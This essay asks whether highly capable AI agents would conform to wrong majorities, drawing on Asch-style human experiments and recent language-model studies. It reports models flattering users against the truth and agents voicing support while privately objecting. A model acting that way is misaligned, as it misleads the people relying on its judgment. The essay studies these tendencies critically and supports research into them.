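# Whether Highly Capable AI Agents Would Be Susceptible to Conformity and Groupthink

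## What conformity, herding, groupthink and shared error are

Conformity means moving one's answer or behaviour towards a group's because it is the group's. Psychologists have studied it in people since at least the 1930s. The best-known experiments are Solomon Asch's from the early 1950s, in which students judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. More recently, computer scientists have run similar experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These experiments have a practical purpose because developers now set several models to work on one task and let each read what the others write.

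People usually call a model an agent when it works over many steps and can act, for instance by running code or sending messages. A highly capable agent is one that performs at least as well as the best humans on most intellectual tasks. This definition doesn't rule out bias. An agent could outscore every human engineer on an exam and still give way when seven colleagues disagree with it. Some people expect such agents to resist the crowd because they would reason better than people do and wouldn't need to be accepted. How far they are right depends on why a group goes wrong, since all its members can reach the same wrong answer without any of them having given way to another.

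### Evidence and acceptance

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard criticized earlier researchers for using the word "group" carelessly for several different kinds of influence, and distinguished two of them. Under informational influence, people follow others because they take the others' answers as evidence of what is true, as when a traveller follows the crowd to the baggage carousel. Under normative influence, people follow others to be accepted or to avoid conflict, whatever they themselves believe, as when an employee praises a plan that he thinks is bad.

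Normative and informational influence usually occur together, and Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate them with a version of Asch's line task. Thirteen students gave their answers aloud, face to face with three accomplices of the experimenters, and made an average of 7.08 errors in the accomplices' direction. Another thirteen sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, so that in principle nobody could tell whose answer was whose. They still averaged 5.92 such errors, far more than people make alone, and Deutsch and Gerard attributed these remaining errors to informational influence. A further fifteen had the same partitions but were also promised theatre tickets if their group was among those with the fewest mistakes. This reward for accuracy doubled the errors, to 12.47, and seven of the fifteen mentioned, unprompted, a feeling of obligation to the others. Many students behind the partitions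 had not realised that they were anonymous, so fear of disapproval may account for some of the 5.92 errors.

Informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, a real change of mind, according to the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*. But normative influence can stop at public compliance, where someone says one thing and still believes another.

It is hard to determine whether a language model can want acceptance, so researchers mostly study behaviour instead. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, told each model that it was in a meeting of twenty, voting on whether to display a banana or an apple. They assigned it a preference for one fruit and reported that other participants preferred the other. They then varied one sentence, which described the ballot as either secret or open with names attached. The other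 participants' opinions carried the same information both times, yet four of the six models followed them more often when the ballot was open. The models may only be imitating how people behave in meetings, but that would lead a committee of agents to the same bad decision as a real desire for acceptance.

*Four Failures of Deliberating Groups* (Sunstein and Hastie, 2008) uses these two influences, informational signals and reputational pressure, to explain, among other things, why discussion pushes groups to extremes and why facts that everybody knows crowd out facts that only one member knows. Neither influence can explain why people who never spoke to each other make the same mistake.

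### One faulty bridge, eight approvals

Suppose that eight agents review the design of a bridge. One steel plate, which joins two main beams, is too thin for the load. All eight approve the design. The vote looks the same in each of the versions below, but what the agents believed does not. ("Believed" can be given a plain meaning for an artificial agent: the verdict it would give at that moment if asked in private, with nothing riding on the answer.)

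**Pressure to agree.** All eight agents have checked the plate, found it too thin, and believe the bridge is unsafe. They all say it is safe anyway, because the project leader has made clear that the client expects approval, each agent assumes the others are satisfied, and nobody wants to be the one who holds things up.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately reject a position but each thinks they are alone. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports something like it in groups of twenty language-model agents, sixteen of which were instructed to hold private objections to a policy. Depending on the model, 64 to 94% of the objectors sounded neutral or supportive in the discussion. YS had also told the agents that they wanted to fit in and that most others agreed, but without those two statements the figure was still 52 to 92%. A model may, however,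 drop an objection it was assigned more easily than a conclusion it reached itself.

**Copying earlier choices.** Here the agents report one after another, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the calculations behind them. Each also has a private signal, which is evidence that doesn't come from what others say or do. In this example, the signal is the agent's own check of the plate, which is usually right but not always. The first two checks miss the fault, so those two agents approve. The third agent's check finds the fault, but the agent reckons that two approvals outweigh one contrary result, and it approves as well. The fourth agent knows that the third would have approved whatever its check had shown, so it is in the same position as the third, and so are the rest. All eight agents approve, even though six of the eight checks found the fault. They are all sincere, because each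 weighed everything it could see and thought the bridge more likely safe than not.

Economists call this an informational cascade, a state in which each agent rationally ignores its own evidence and copies earlier choices, so that no new evidence reaches the group. Herding is a broader term for many agents making the same choice because each has seen earlier agents make it. Usage varies, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the theory, uses "herd" for any group whose members all act alike from some point on. That would include agents who can read one another's evidence and correctly settle on rejecting the bridge.

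**Groupthink.** The psychologist Irving Janis gave this name to a cohesive group's drive for agreement that overrides its appraisal of alternatives. In this version, the eight agents have reviewed many bridges together and have come to think of themselves as a team that gets designs approved. One of them proposes approval early on, the discussion turns to the schedule, and nobody checks the plate. All eight say the bridge is safe and believe it, and none of them has contrary evidence because nobody looked for any.

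In *Group think*, Janis distinguished groupthink from silence out of fear. In groupthink, members have absorbed the group's norms and stop thinking critically without meaning to. He expected that as members felt more accepted, they would censor themselves less, but groupthink would tend to increase. If he was right, an agent with no fear of rejection would not censor itself out of fear but could still be susceptible to groupthink.

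**Shared error.** Now the agents work separately, without communicating. Each checks the plate using the same reference table, which overstates the strength of that grade of steel. Eight agents believe that the bridge is safe and say so. This is correlated error, the tendency of several agents to be wrong on the same questions, whether or not they influence each other. It is not conformity, because no agent here influenced another.

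Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was about 60% among 71 models on one public leaderboard and 42% among 349 models on another, compared with a third and 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make two models that were both right appear to share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions flawed questions as one possible cause of a similar pattern between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, in a sample of only 46 questions.

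Shared error can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

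Which precaution would have saved the bridge depends on the version:

| Precaution | Pressure to agree | Copying | Groupthink | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secret ballot after the discussion | Exposes the fault | No help | No help | No help |
| Everyone reads everyone's calculations | Exposes the fault | Exposes the fault | Only if someone notices that one is missing | No help |
| Separate, private reviews before any contact | Exposes the fault | Exposes the fault | Probably exposes it | No help |
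| A physical load test of the plate | Exposes the fault | Exposes the fault | Exposes the fault | Exposes the fault |

Real committees will have a mix of these problems. For example, two members may be afraid to speak, three may be copying other members, and the rest may have all read the same inaccurate table.

### When following the majority is sensible

It can still be reasonable to follow a majority. If seven competent reviewers have each checked the plate and found it sound, an eighth who disagrees has probably made a mistake and should defer to them. Deutsch and Gerard compared other people's judgments to the reading of a measuring instrument. Someone who misjudges the length of a line and then learns that a reliable instrument gives a different length has good reason to reconsider. A majority can influence a person in the same way, whether or not the person wants to be liked.

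In other cases no option is correct in itself, and what matters is that everyone chooses the same one. A country can drive on the left or the right, as long as each driver does what the others do. A team of agents that has to agree on a file name format is in much the same situation, with lower stakes.

The harmful cases are therefore a subset, and experimenters have to decide which cases to count. The usual measure is the conformity rate, which in its standard form is the share of trials in which an agent drops its own answer for the majority's wrong one. An agent that ignored everybody would score zero, but it would also reject every correction it was offered. Definitions of the rate vary. Bito and colleagues count votes for the fruit that the other participants prefer, where neither fruit is correct. YS counts objectors whose public statements are neutral or supportive, so an objector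 that only hedges counts as having conformed. Percentages from these two experiments can't be compared directly. De Marzo and colleagues instead measure the majority force, which is how strongly a model's choice follows the majority's when neither option is better.

### Peers, users and text

A language-model agent learns what other agents think from text, because software pastes their answers into its input. It has no facial expressions or other physical cues to read. In the fruit experiment, the social pressure consisted entirely of a few lines naming each person consulted and the fruit that person preferred, plus the sentence about the ballot. The system's designer chooses what goes into those lines. Many models now use chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before they answer, and a designer can pass those steps on to the other agents or pass on only the answers. If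 the agents receive only the answers, they are in the same position as the bridge reviewers who copied one another.

An experimenter can also delete the other agents' answers from a model's input and ask it the same question again, which is impossible with a person who has already heard the others speak. If the model still approves the bridge, the other agents' answers were not needed to produce the mistake.

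Conformity to other agents also differs from sycophancy, which *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes as responding in line with the user's stated or implied beliefs, often at the expense of the truth. Sycophancy doesn't require a group. An agent conforms if it approves the bridge because seven other agents did, but it is sycophantic if it approves because the engineer who asked for the review plainly hopes to hear that the design is fine.

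When a model gives way to a user, it can also be unclear whether it is treating the user's view as evidence or seeking acceptance. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models the same questions 50 or 100 times each to measure how steady their answers were, and then had a user suggest a different, wrong answer. They call any yielding to the user "conformity", which is a wider sense than the one used for groups. On economics questions, the models gave way an average of 10% of the time when their answers had never varied and 38% of the time when they had. Guo and colleagues treat yielding after perfectly steady answers as pure sycophancy. That seems a little hasty, because a model can give the same answer a hundred times and still treat an objection as new evidence.

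Conformity to peers can be hard to distinguish from a tendency to please users. Bito and colleagues put the other participants' opinions in the part of the input that normally holds a user's words. A model that has learned to please users might follow those opinions partly for that reason, and the conformity rate would not separate this effect from conformity to peers.

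## The argument that capable agents would resist the crowd, and the charge that it is circular

Few of the people who expect highly capable agents to resist a wrong majority have argued for it at length. Most published statements run to a sentence or two and concern bias in general or the failings of company boards. The business school IMD tells directors that people are susceptible to groupthink while AI tools "analyze data objectively". Corporate Board Member's *Beware 'AI Think'* argues instead that AI will not cure groupthink and is prone to echo chambers of its own. The argument for resistance has at least four versions, and parts of each are reconstructed here because no full published statement seems to exist.

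### No need to be accepted

1. People conform because evolution gave them a need for other people's acceptance.
2. An artificial agent did not evolve and has no such need.
3. Nothing else would make it conform.
4. So it would not conform.

Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), comes closest to stating this. He reports a proposal that humans evolved to hold socially useful beliefs even when those beliefs are false. For example, people may overrate their chances of success because confidence wins them allies. If this bias towards popular or self-serving theories is strong enough, Sotala argues, a mind without it could be far better at finding true theories. He adds that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind, might never have human biases. But he doesn't say that nothing else could make an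 AGI conform, so Premise 3 is a reconstruction. The conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Jack Resnick, a law student at Stanford, makes a similar case about company boards in ECGI's *AI directors and the independence illusion*. He discusses Zhaoyi Li's proposal to let AI systems serve as independent directors with votes, and writes that they would have no social networks to compromise their judgment, no careers to protect and no emotional attachments. One of his examples is the board of Jack Dorsey's company Block, which paid $300 million for a struggling music service owned by Dorsey's friend Jay-Z. An AI director would have had no friendship to protect, but it might still have voted for the purchase if it took the other directors' unanimous support as evidence that the deal was sound.

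Informational influence is therefore the obvious counterexample to premise 3. An agent that did not care about being accepted would not have approved the bridge to please the project leader, but it could still have approved it by copying others.

### Better reasoning

1. People follow wrong majorities because they reason badly, or lack the time and attention to reason well.
2. A highly capable agent reasons well and has time and attention to spare.
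3. So it would not follow wrong majorities.

The closest source is again Sotala, who treats some human biases as shortcuts that do about as well as a brain with limited computing power can manage. For example, people asked how much a company will have grown in five years tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has been growing so far. A digital mind might be able to edit such shortcuts. Sotala also cites research by Stanovich and West in which more intelligent people were less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one saw it coming. He concludes that limited computing power causes at least some of the flaws in human reasoning.

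Applying this to groups assumes that conformity is the same kind of shortcut. On this assumption, a reviewer asks what the others think instead of whether the steel plate is strong enough, but would do the calculation if they had more capacity. That is plausible in some cases, but neither of the two biases Sotala mentions involves a group, and a correlation among people does not show that a bias disappears altogether in an agent more capable than any of them.

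### Checking for oneself

1. A reasoner needs other people's opinions only on questions that it cannot settle itself.
2. A highly capable agent can settle questions itself, by calculating, running code or reading the sources.
3. So a majority's opinion gives it no reason to change its answer.

This version of the argument is almost entirely a reconstruction. Board Agenda's *Boards may evolve a duty to use AI* (2023) only hints at it, mentioning the idea that robot directors could counter groupthink and that skills and expertise could simply be programmed in.

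Premise 1 is too strong, because checks can fail. An accountant who adds up a column correctly 99 times out of 100 still benefits from having a second accountant check the total, and should recheck the sum if three others get a different one.

Premise 2 is doubtful for a different reason. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, the sociologist Collins (2024) argues that human knowledge belongs to societies, and that a brain mostly extracts it from the groups around it. He compares a person to a thermometer, whose reading depends on the liquid it sits in. An agent that checks a bridge would be in much the same position. It can do the arithmetic itself, but it takes the strength of the steel from a reference table, the expected traffic from a survey and the safety margin from a building code. Other people agreed on all of these before the agent started, and it accepts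 them on trust.

### Self-repair

1. An agent that can examine and change itself has an incentive to remove any irrationality that costs it resources.
2. Giving way to wrong majorities is such an irrationality.
3. The agent can find this irrationality in itself and remove it at an acceptable cost.
4. So it would remove it.

Premise 1 comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote about the dangers of AI, not about conformity. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves and come to represent their goals as economic utility functions, which give each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

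His reasoning is clearest in a talk from the year before, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007). He defines a vulnerability as anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. Suppose someone prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. They will keep driving between the three cities, using up fuel without ever ending up better off.

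Inconsistent beliefs can be just as expensive. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance that a bridge will pass a load test and a 60% chance that it will fail. The agent should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bridge passes, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it fails. A bookmaker who sells the agent both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, whatever happens. Omohundro relies on a theorem that an agent without these vulnerabilities must act as if it maximised expected utility, given some utility function and probabilities that it updates correctly on new evidence.

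Evolution also removes irrationality, but only in situations that arise. Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Evolution had not corrected this mistake because the bird's ancestors had never encountered bumpers. A self-improving agent, he argues, would look for its vulnerabilities ahead of time, including ones that nobody had yet exploited. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, adds that the agent has this incentive only if the repair doesn't take too many resources.

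Sotala similarly suggests that digital minds could rewrite their own algorithms to remove biases. Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, rejects Omohundro's picture of AI as a perfectly rational economic agent, but he too expects an AGI to notice a contradiction in its own design and recommend a redesign.

Premise 2 is the weak point, because an agent can follow a wrong majority without being inconsistent. Suppose it gives the faulty bridge a 20% chance of passing, then raises that to 95% after hearing seven colleagues approve it. If it also lowers its estimate of failure to 5%, no pair of tickets guarantees the bookmaker a profit. The agent has only overestimated how reliable its colleagues are. It may lose money in the long run to people who know better, which gives it a reason to improve, but to improve it has to find out which majorities were wrong.

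A preference for agreement is even less likely to disappear. Omohundro separates an agent's preferences from its beliefs and objects only to preferences that are inconsistent. He also expects agents to protect their utility functions, because an agent whose goals changed would act against its current goals. By his reasoning, an agent that came out of training with a stable preference for agreeing with its colleagues would protect that preference.

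### The charge of circularity

People who find it obvious that highly capable agents would be immune to the crowd often have a much shorter argument in mind. Highly capable agents reason without bias, and giving way to a wrong majority is a bias, so they do not give way to wrong majorities.

Whether the argument is circular depends on what "highly capable" means. If it means "reasons without bias", the conclusion is true by definition, provided that every surrender to a wrong majority counts as bias, even a reasonable decision to defer that turned out badly. But the argument then can't be used to predict whether a real system will resist majorities, because we would have to find that out before calling the system highly capable.

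Alternatively, "highly capable" can mean only that the agent performs very well. Developers could build such a system and testers could recognise it. But the claim that it would be immune to majority pressure is then empirical, and the short argument contains no evidence for it. The argument seems persuasive only to someone who switches definitions, using high performance to decide which systems are highly capable and freedom from bias to decide how they behave.

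The same thing could happen with "good driver". If the term means someone who never causes a crash, good drivers never cause crashes by definition, and no insurer needs to check the records. The insurer does need to check them if the term means someone who got top marks in the driving test.

Resnick calls the case for AI directors "almost tautological", on the grounds that genuine independence requires having no relationships and only non-human directors can meet that condition. He intends this as praise, but he comes close to conceding that the case is circular. If independence means having no relationships, an AI director is independent by definition, but how it will vote after hearing seven others is still unknown.

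Loosemore objects to a similar move in the debate over AI risk. He accuses writers on that subject of redefining "intelligence" so that a machine could count as superintelligent while ignoring obvious evidence of its own mistakes.

Economic theory can't settle the question either. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that economists usually assume people know everything and make no mental mistakes, much as physicists assume surfaces have no friction. To a first approximation, he writes, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or humans. If an economic model of error-free agents showed that AIs would not be biased towards the majority, it would show the same about people.

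Not every version of the argument is circular. Omohundro, for example, describes a process that is supposed to make capable agents rational. He could be wrong about that process, so his claim is not true by definition.

A defender can also argue from performance. Loosemore asks how a machine that ignored a huge inconsistency in its own reasoning could have become superintelligent, since it would presumably have made the same kind of mistake throughout its development. By the same logic, an agent that regularly abandoned correct answers under pressure would get too many things wrong to count as highly capable. This argument works for any flaw that affects the tasks used to measure capability. But if an agent is tested alone, its scores don't show how it would respond to a majority.

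### Ideal reasoners and trained ones

Omohundro describes perfect rationality as the limit that a self-improving agent approaches as it inspects its own design and chooses what to fix. Present language models instead get their abilities from training, in which developers adjust billions of internal numbers so that the models do better on a large set of examples and tasks.

Training in this sense resembles evolution as Omohundro describes it. It corrects errors in situations that come up during training and may leave others uncorrected. If a model rarely has to hold on to a correct answer against several confident colleagues during training, a committee may expose an error that training never corrected, as the bumper did with the bird. Developers could add such situations to training, but then the resistance would come from that particular training, and a model that is just as capable in other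 respects might not have it.

Loosemore objects to the ideal reasoner on other grounds. Writing around 2014, he noted that nobody had built a general intelligence of the strictly logical kind that Omohundro and others had in mind. The general intelligences that did exist were people, whose messier minds weigh many loose constraints at once. He thought it odd to call any behaviour inevitable in machines that did not exist. Language models have since come much closer to general intelligence than any system available to him, and they are neural networks, which have more in common with the messier kind. This weakens any argument that starts from a theorem about ideal agents, though it doesn't show that language models would conform.

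### Sound members and a sound group

Suppose that training did produce an agent with no bias at all. Eight such agents could still make a bad committee.

Omohundro himself remarks, in discussing agents made of many parts, that irrationality in the whole often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational. The copying version of the bridge review shows that a group can fail even without conflict. Every reviewer there reasoned sensibly, and more intelligence would have helped the later ones only if it got them access to the earlier calculations.

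Sotala writes that organisations can counter people's individual biases with measures such as peer review, but that working in an organisation can introduce new biases, such as groupthink. He is more hopeful about copies of a digital mind, which could share the same goals and cooperate perfectly, without having to guard against cheating. That would remove some reasons for flattering a boss or hiding bad news. But copies with the same goals are also likely to have the same blind spots. If one misreads a table, the others probably will too, and perfect cooperation would not correct the shared error and might make it worse.

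*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes an experiment by researchers at INSEAD and Wharton, two business schools, in which human groups and a simulated board of AI agents discussed the same business case. The AI board did significantly better on several criteria, including the quality of its decisions and its use of evidence. Those ratings cannot show whether the simulated directors reached their views independently or followed whichever of them spoke first, because a group that follows its first speaker can still produce a good plan if that speaker is right.

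### Human text and human approval

An AI that engineers designed from scratch might well have no human social instincts. Sotala warns against assuming otherwise, because people tend to imagine non-human minds as human even when told not to. But he distinguishes such an AI from an upload, a copy of a human brain running on a computer, which would start with human biases and have to work to remove them. He wrote before language models existed in their present form. Although they are not copies of brains, they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and in that respect they may be closer to uploads than to an AI designed from scratch.

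Models learn by predicting what comes next in this text, which includes meetings, forum threads and novels in which the last person to speak goes along with everyone else. A model that has learned to continue such passages realistically has also learned when people give in, and it can reproduce that behaviour without having their motive for it.

In Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, the psychologists Mahzarin Banaji and Steven Lehr describe finding humanlike behaviour without an obvious human motive. They were studying cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. People often relieve it by changing the attitude. Someone who writes an essay against their own view tends to move towards the view it argues for, especially if they feel they chose to write it.

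Banaji and Lehr had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. In one condition they told it which side to take. In the other they said it was free to choose, but that one of the two essays would help them more. GPT-4o's ratings shifted toward the side it had argued, and they shifted much further when it had supposedly chosen freely. In that condition it rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after a favourable essay than after an unfavourable one. Similar experiments on Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi showed the same pattern.

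Lehr acknowledges that part of this result has a simple explanation, since a favourable essay in a model's input makes further favourable text more likely. He doesn't think this explains why the illusion of choice made such a difference. Perhaps GPT-4o was imitating how people write after making a choice. The experiment tested attitudes, not conformity, and used one model, now old. Still, it is a good reason to doubt the inference that an agent with no need for acceptance won't behave as if it had one.

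Training by human approval may add something closer to a motive. After a model has learned from text, developers commonly show people pairs of its answers and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the first so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If the raters are even slightly inclined to prefer answers that agree with them, training will reward agreement whether or not the answer is true, and the result is sycophancy. Collins describes such human intervention as socialising the models retrospectively. In his view, people are trying to instil acceptable behaviour in models that never had the early upbringing through which children learn moral understanding.

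This weakens premise 2 of the argument from missing social needs. A language model did not evolve in a tribe where rejection could mean death, but people's approval helped determine which of its habits survived training, much as acceptance by the tribe may have helped determine which human habits survived. A habit of seeking approval could affect the model's behavior as a need for acceptance would, even if the model feels nothing.

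It is less certain that this habit extends from users to other agents. Raters usually reward a model for pleasing the person who asked, so a model might learn to flatter users but still keep its answer when other agents disagree. Developers also train models on problems with an automatic check, such as code that has to pass tests, where agreeing with a mistake earns no reward. Training as a whole could therefore make a model either more or less likely to conform.

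### Two weaker claims

Instead of claiming complete immunity, a defender can claim that conformity falls as capability rises, other things being equal. This weaker claim isn't circular, because researchers can measure capability and conformity separately. It also fits the evidence that more intelligent people are less prone to some biases.

Good reasoning would produce some of this effect automatically. Suppose an agent's own checks are right 90% of the time and each colleague's are right 70% of the time. The question is yes-or-no, their errors are independent, and both answers are equally likely at the outset. The agent's check gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of its answer. Each colleague who disagrees gives odds of 7 to 3 against it, so two give about 5.4 to 1 and three about 12.7 to 1. The agent should therefore keep its answer if two colleagues disagree and switch if three do. If its own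 accuracy rises to 99%, it should keep its answer against five and switch only when six disagree.

But the argument only works if the agent improves faster than its colleagues. When everyone is right 99% of the time, two colleagues who disagree with the agent outweigh its own check, just as they do when everyone is right 70% of the time. A committee of highly capable agents would be wrong less often, but an outnumbered member would have as much reason to give way as it would on a less capable committee.

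Conformity is also hard to compare between weak and strong models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) counts conformity only when a model abandons an answer that it gets right on its own. A weak model has few right answers to abandon, so it can look as resistant as a strong one. For this reason, the paper plots conformity against model size and also marks how much of each task the model could solve before it saw any peer's answer. A comparison that omits this baseline could hide a real fall in conformity or make it look like a rise.

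The defender can also fall back on limiting the claim to questions the agent can verify. If seven colleagues insist that a program works and the agent runs it and watches it crash, their opinion should count for almost nothing. This is probably the defender's strongest claim, and it covers a lot of useful work in mathematics and programming. It doesn't apply to questions such as which of two policies is fairer or which project a company should fund, which people often set up committees to decide.

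The argument could become circular too. If an agent gives way to the group and a defender replies that it evidently couldn't verify the answer, no result could count against the claim. To avoid this, someone has to establish beforehand what the agent can verify, for instance by testing it alone. Even an agent that can check may not do so, as in the groupthink version of the bridge review.

### What each version would have to show

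Anyone who argues that AI agents would resist the crowd because they lack social needs has to show that training didn't give them something similar. Bito and colleagues ran one such test by comparing secret and open ballots, and most of their models failed it. Even a model that passed could still be subject to informational influence.

Testing the argument from better reasoning would require comparing agents that differ in capability but had similar training, on questions that all of them can answer alone. If the argument is right, the more capable agents should give in to wrong majorities less often. They should also be at least as willing as the others to accept a correction when the majority is right, because otherwise they are only more stubborn.

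An agent that is supposed to check for itself has to do so even when its colleagues already agree, and then trust the result over their opinion. Testers could have the colleagues back a different answer and see whether the agent's verdict changes. The testers would also need to know how much of the agent's real work consists of questions it can check, and whether its colleagues use the same sources.

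Self-repair requires the most, because the agent would have to notice that it gives way too easily, regard this as a fault rather than one of its goals, and be able to change it with reasonable effort. Sotala notes that most of the advantages he describes depend on minds being easy enough to modify, and that improvement could be slow if intelligence is a collection of special tricks. Noticing the fault may also be difficult, because an agent's explanation of why it agreed is weak evidence of the real cause. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) criticises earlier research for relying on such explanations, on the grounds that GPT-4 was probably repeating the language of scientific texts from its training when it attributed its conformity to "Bayesian reasoning". An agent that accepted this explanation would see no reason to change.

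## What experiments on people found about conformity and intelligence

The argument from missing social needs depends on people conforming mainly because they want to be accepted, and the argument from better reasoning depends on people who reason better conforming less often. Experiments since the 1930s partly support the claim about acceptance, but the evidence about reasoning is more limited than one might expect.

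### Asch's lines

Solomon Asch designed a task so easy that nobody should have needed help with it. He first reported his experiments with this task in 1951 and gave the fullest account of them in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956).

In each session a group of male students sat in a classroom and looked at two cards. One card showed a single line and the other three, one of which was the same length as the first. The students took turns calling out the number of the matching line. All but one were accomplices (psychologists call them confederates). On 12 of the 18 comparisons, the critical trials, the accomplices all chose the same wrong line, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. On the other six they answered correctly so that they would seem trustworthy. The real subject sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else before he spoke. He usually faced seven to nine accomplices,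 who spoke firmly but didn't argue with him or act surprised when he disagreed.

Another 37 students judged the same lines without hearing anyone else's answers. They got 0.7% of the critical trials wrong, and 35 of them made no mistakes. The 123 subjects who faced a majority got 36.8% wrong, or about 4.4 out of 12 on average. Most of these errors matched the majority's answer, and nearly all the rest were compromises, in which the subject chose a line whose length fell between the majority's choice and the right one.

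Some accounts of Asch's work give the average error rate as 32% instead of 37%. The lower figure comes from his 1951 report, in which 50 subjects averaged 3.84 errors out of 12, and the higher one comes from the 123 subjects in his 1956 report. Both figures are the share of answers that were wrong, not the share of people who conformed.

The subjects varied widely in how often they conformed. Of the 123, 29 (24%) never went along with the majority and six (5%) did every time. Textbooks tend to report only the conformity. An article from the British Psychological Society describes a survey by Griggs of 20 textbooks, in which 16 mentioned that about 75% of the subjects went along with the majority at least once, but none mentioned that 95% defied it at least once.

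Subjects did not become much more likely to conform as the trials went on. More than half of those who conformed had done so by the second critical trial, and those who resisted early usually resisted to the end. Asch later gave 19 new subjects 36 critical trials instead of 12. Their error rate was 37.6%, and it did not rise significantly from the first third of the session to the last.

Asch also varied the size of the majority. Subjects who faced a single opponent hardly ever gave the wrong answer. With two opponents they did so 13.6% of the time, and with three, 31.8%. Adding more opponents made little further difference.

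When a single accomplice answered correctly throughout, errors fell to about a quarter of their usual rate. According to FORRT's *Conformity*, an open textbook chapter, even one ally can be enough to encourage independent judgement. The error rate was also low, at 9%, when one accomplice broke with the majority by choosing a line even further from the correct length than the majority's choice. He gave the subject no evidence for the correct answer, but he showed that others could disagree, and the subject was no longer the only one who differed from the majority. When an ally joined the majority halfway through, errors returned to their usual level.

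### What the subjects said afterwards

Asch interviewed his subjects immediately after the session and told them about the accomplices only near the end of the interview. Those who had gone along with the group gave two main kinds of explanation, which correspond roughly to informational and normative influence.

Some participants had decided that their eyes or their judgement must be at fault. One man who went along with the group ten times said his own choice often still looked best to him, but he figured the others were right. He insisted that he was thinking only about accuracy and would not have minded standing out.

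Others believed the majority was wrong but kept quiet. Asch describes them as trying desperately to merge into the group to avoid seeming peculiar. One said he had feared alienating people. Many subjects had mixed motives. One man was sure that seven normal people couldn't all be mistaken, but he also didn't want to be the only one disagreeing and was afraid of spoiling Asch's statistics.

A very few participants maintained to the end that they had reported what they saw. Asch doubted that the lines had looked different to them. He thought they had more likely become confused and adopted the majority's judgement without noticing.

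The subjects who resisted were not always confident either. Asch asked 54 of his subjects whether the others had made them doubt their accuracy, and 70% said yes. Some of the most independent believed that the majority was probably right but reported what they saw because the experimenter had asked them to. Their independence came from how they understood their duty rather than from better reasoning about who was right.

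Several subjects suspected that the others were following the first person to speak. If so, eight matching answers were little more evidence than one. Some of these subjects held firm for this reason, but others went along anyway, so recognizing that a majority's agreement may be poor evidence does not guarantee that a person will resist it.

We can't determine from the interviews how common each motive was, because people reported their own behaviour inaccurately. Asch asked 58 subjects how often they had gone along with the group against their own first choice. On average, their estimates were four answers too low, and some who had given way ten times remembered doing so only once or twice. He attributed this mostly to embarrassment.

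### Taking away the audience

Letting people answer privately is a better test of whether they conform to gain acceptance than asking them about their motives. Asch had 14 subjects arrive "late", which gave them an excuse to write their answers down while the accomplices spoke aloud. Their error rate was 12.5%, about a third of the usual rate but still far above the 0.7% error rate of people who judged without hearing a majority.

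Taken at face value, this means speaking in public accounted for about two-thirds of the majority's effect. But the sample was small, and the answers were not fully private. All but one of the 14 participants assumed the experimenter would compare their written answers with the majority's, so some of the remaining errors may also have come from not wanting to look foolish.

Deutsch and Gerard's partitions and buttons, described earlier, had a weaker effect, removing about a sixth of the errors. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which estimate is more accurate. In both, however, a good deal of conformity remained when the others could not hear the subject's answer.

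Deutsch and Gerard also asked some students to write down their own answer before hearing anyone else's. These students made far fewer errors, even when nobody else would see what they had written. Asch had noticed that many of his subjects, once they realised how strong the majority was, made a point of deciding before the first person spoke. He thought this had helped them considerably.

The experiments therefore partly support the argument that agents without social needs would conform less. An agent that didn't care what others thought of it would lack one large source of human conformity. But it could still doubt its own judgment, like the man who followed the others only because he wanted to be accurate.

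### When the answer is hard to see

In a study published in 1935, Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a small point of light moved. The light was stationary but appeared to move, an illusion known as the autokinetic effect, so there was no right answer for subjects to see. People who judged alone each settled on their own typical distance. When two or three of them judged aloud together, their estimates converged on a common range, and they tended to keep to that range when they were later alone again.

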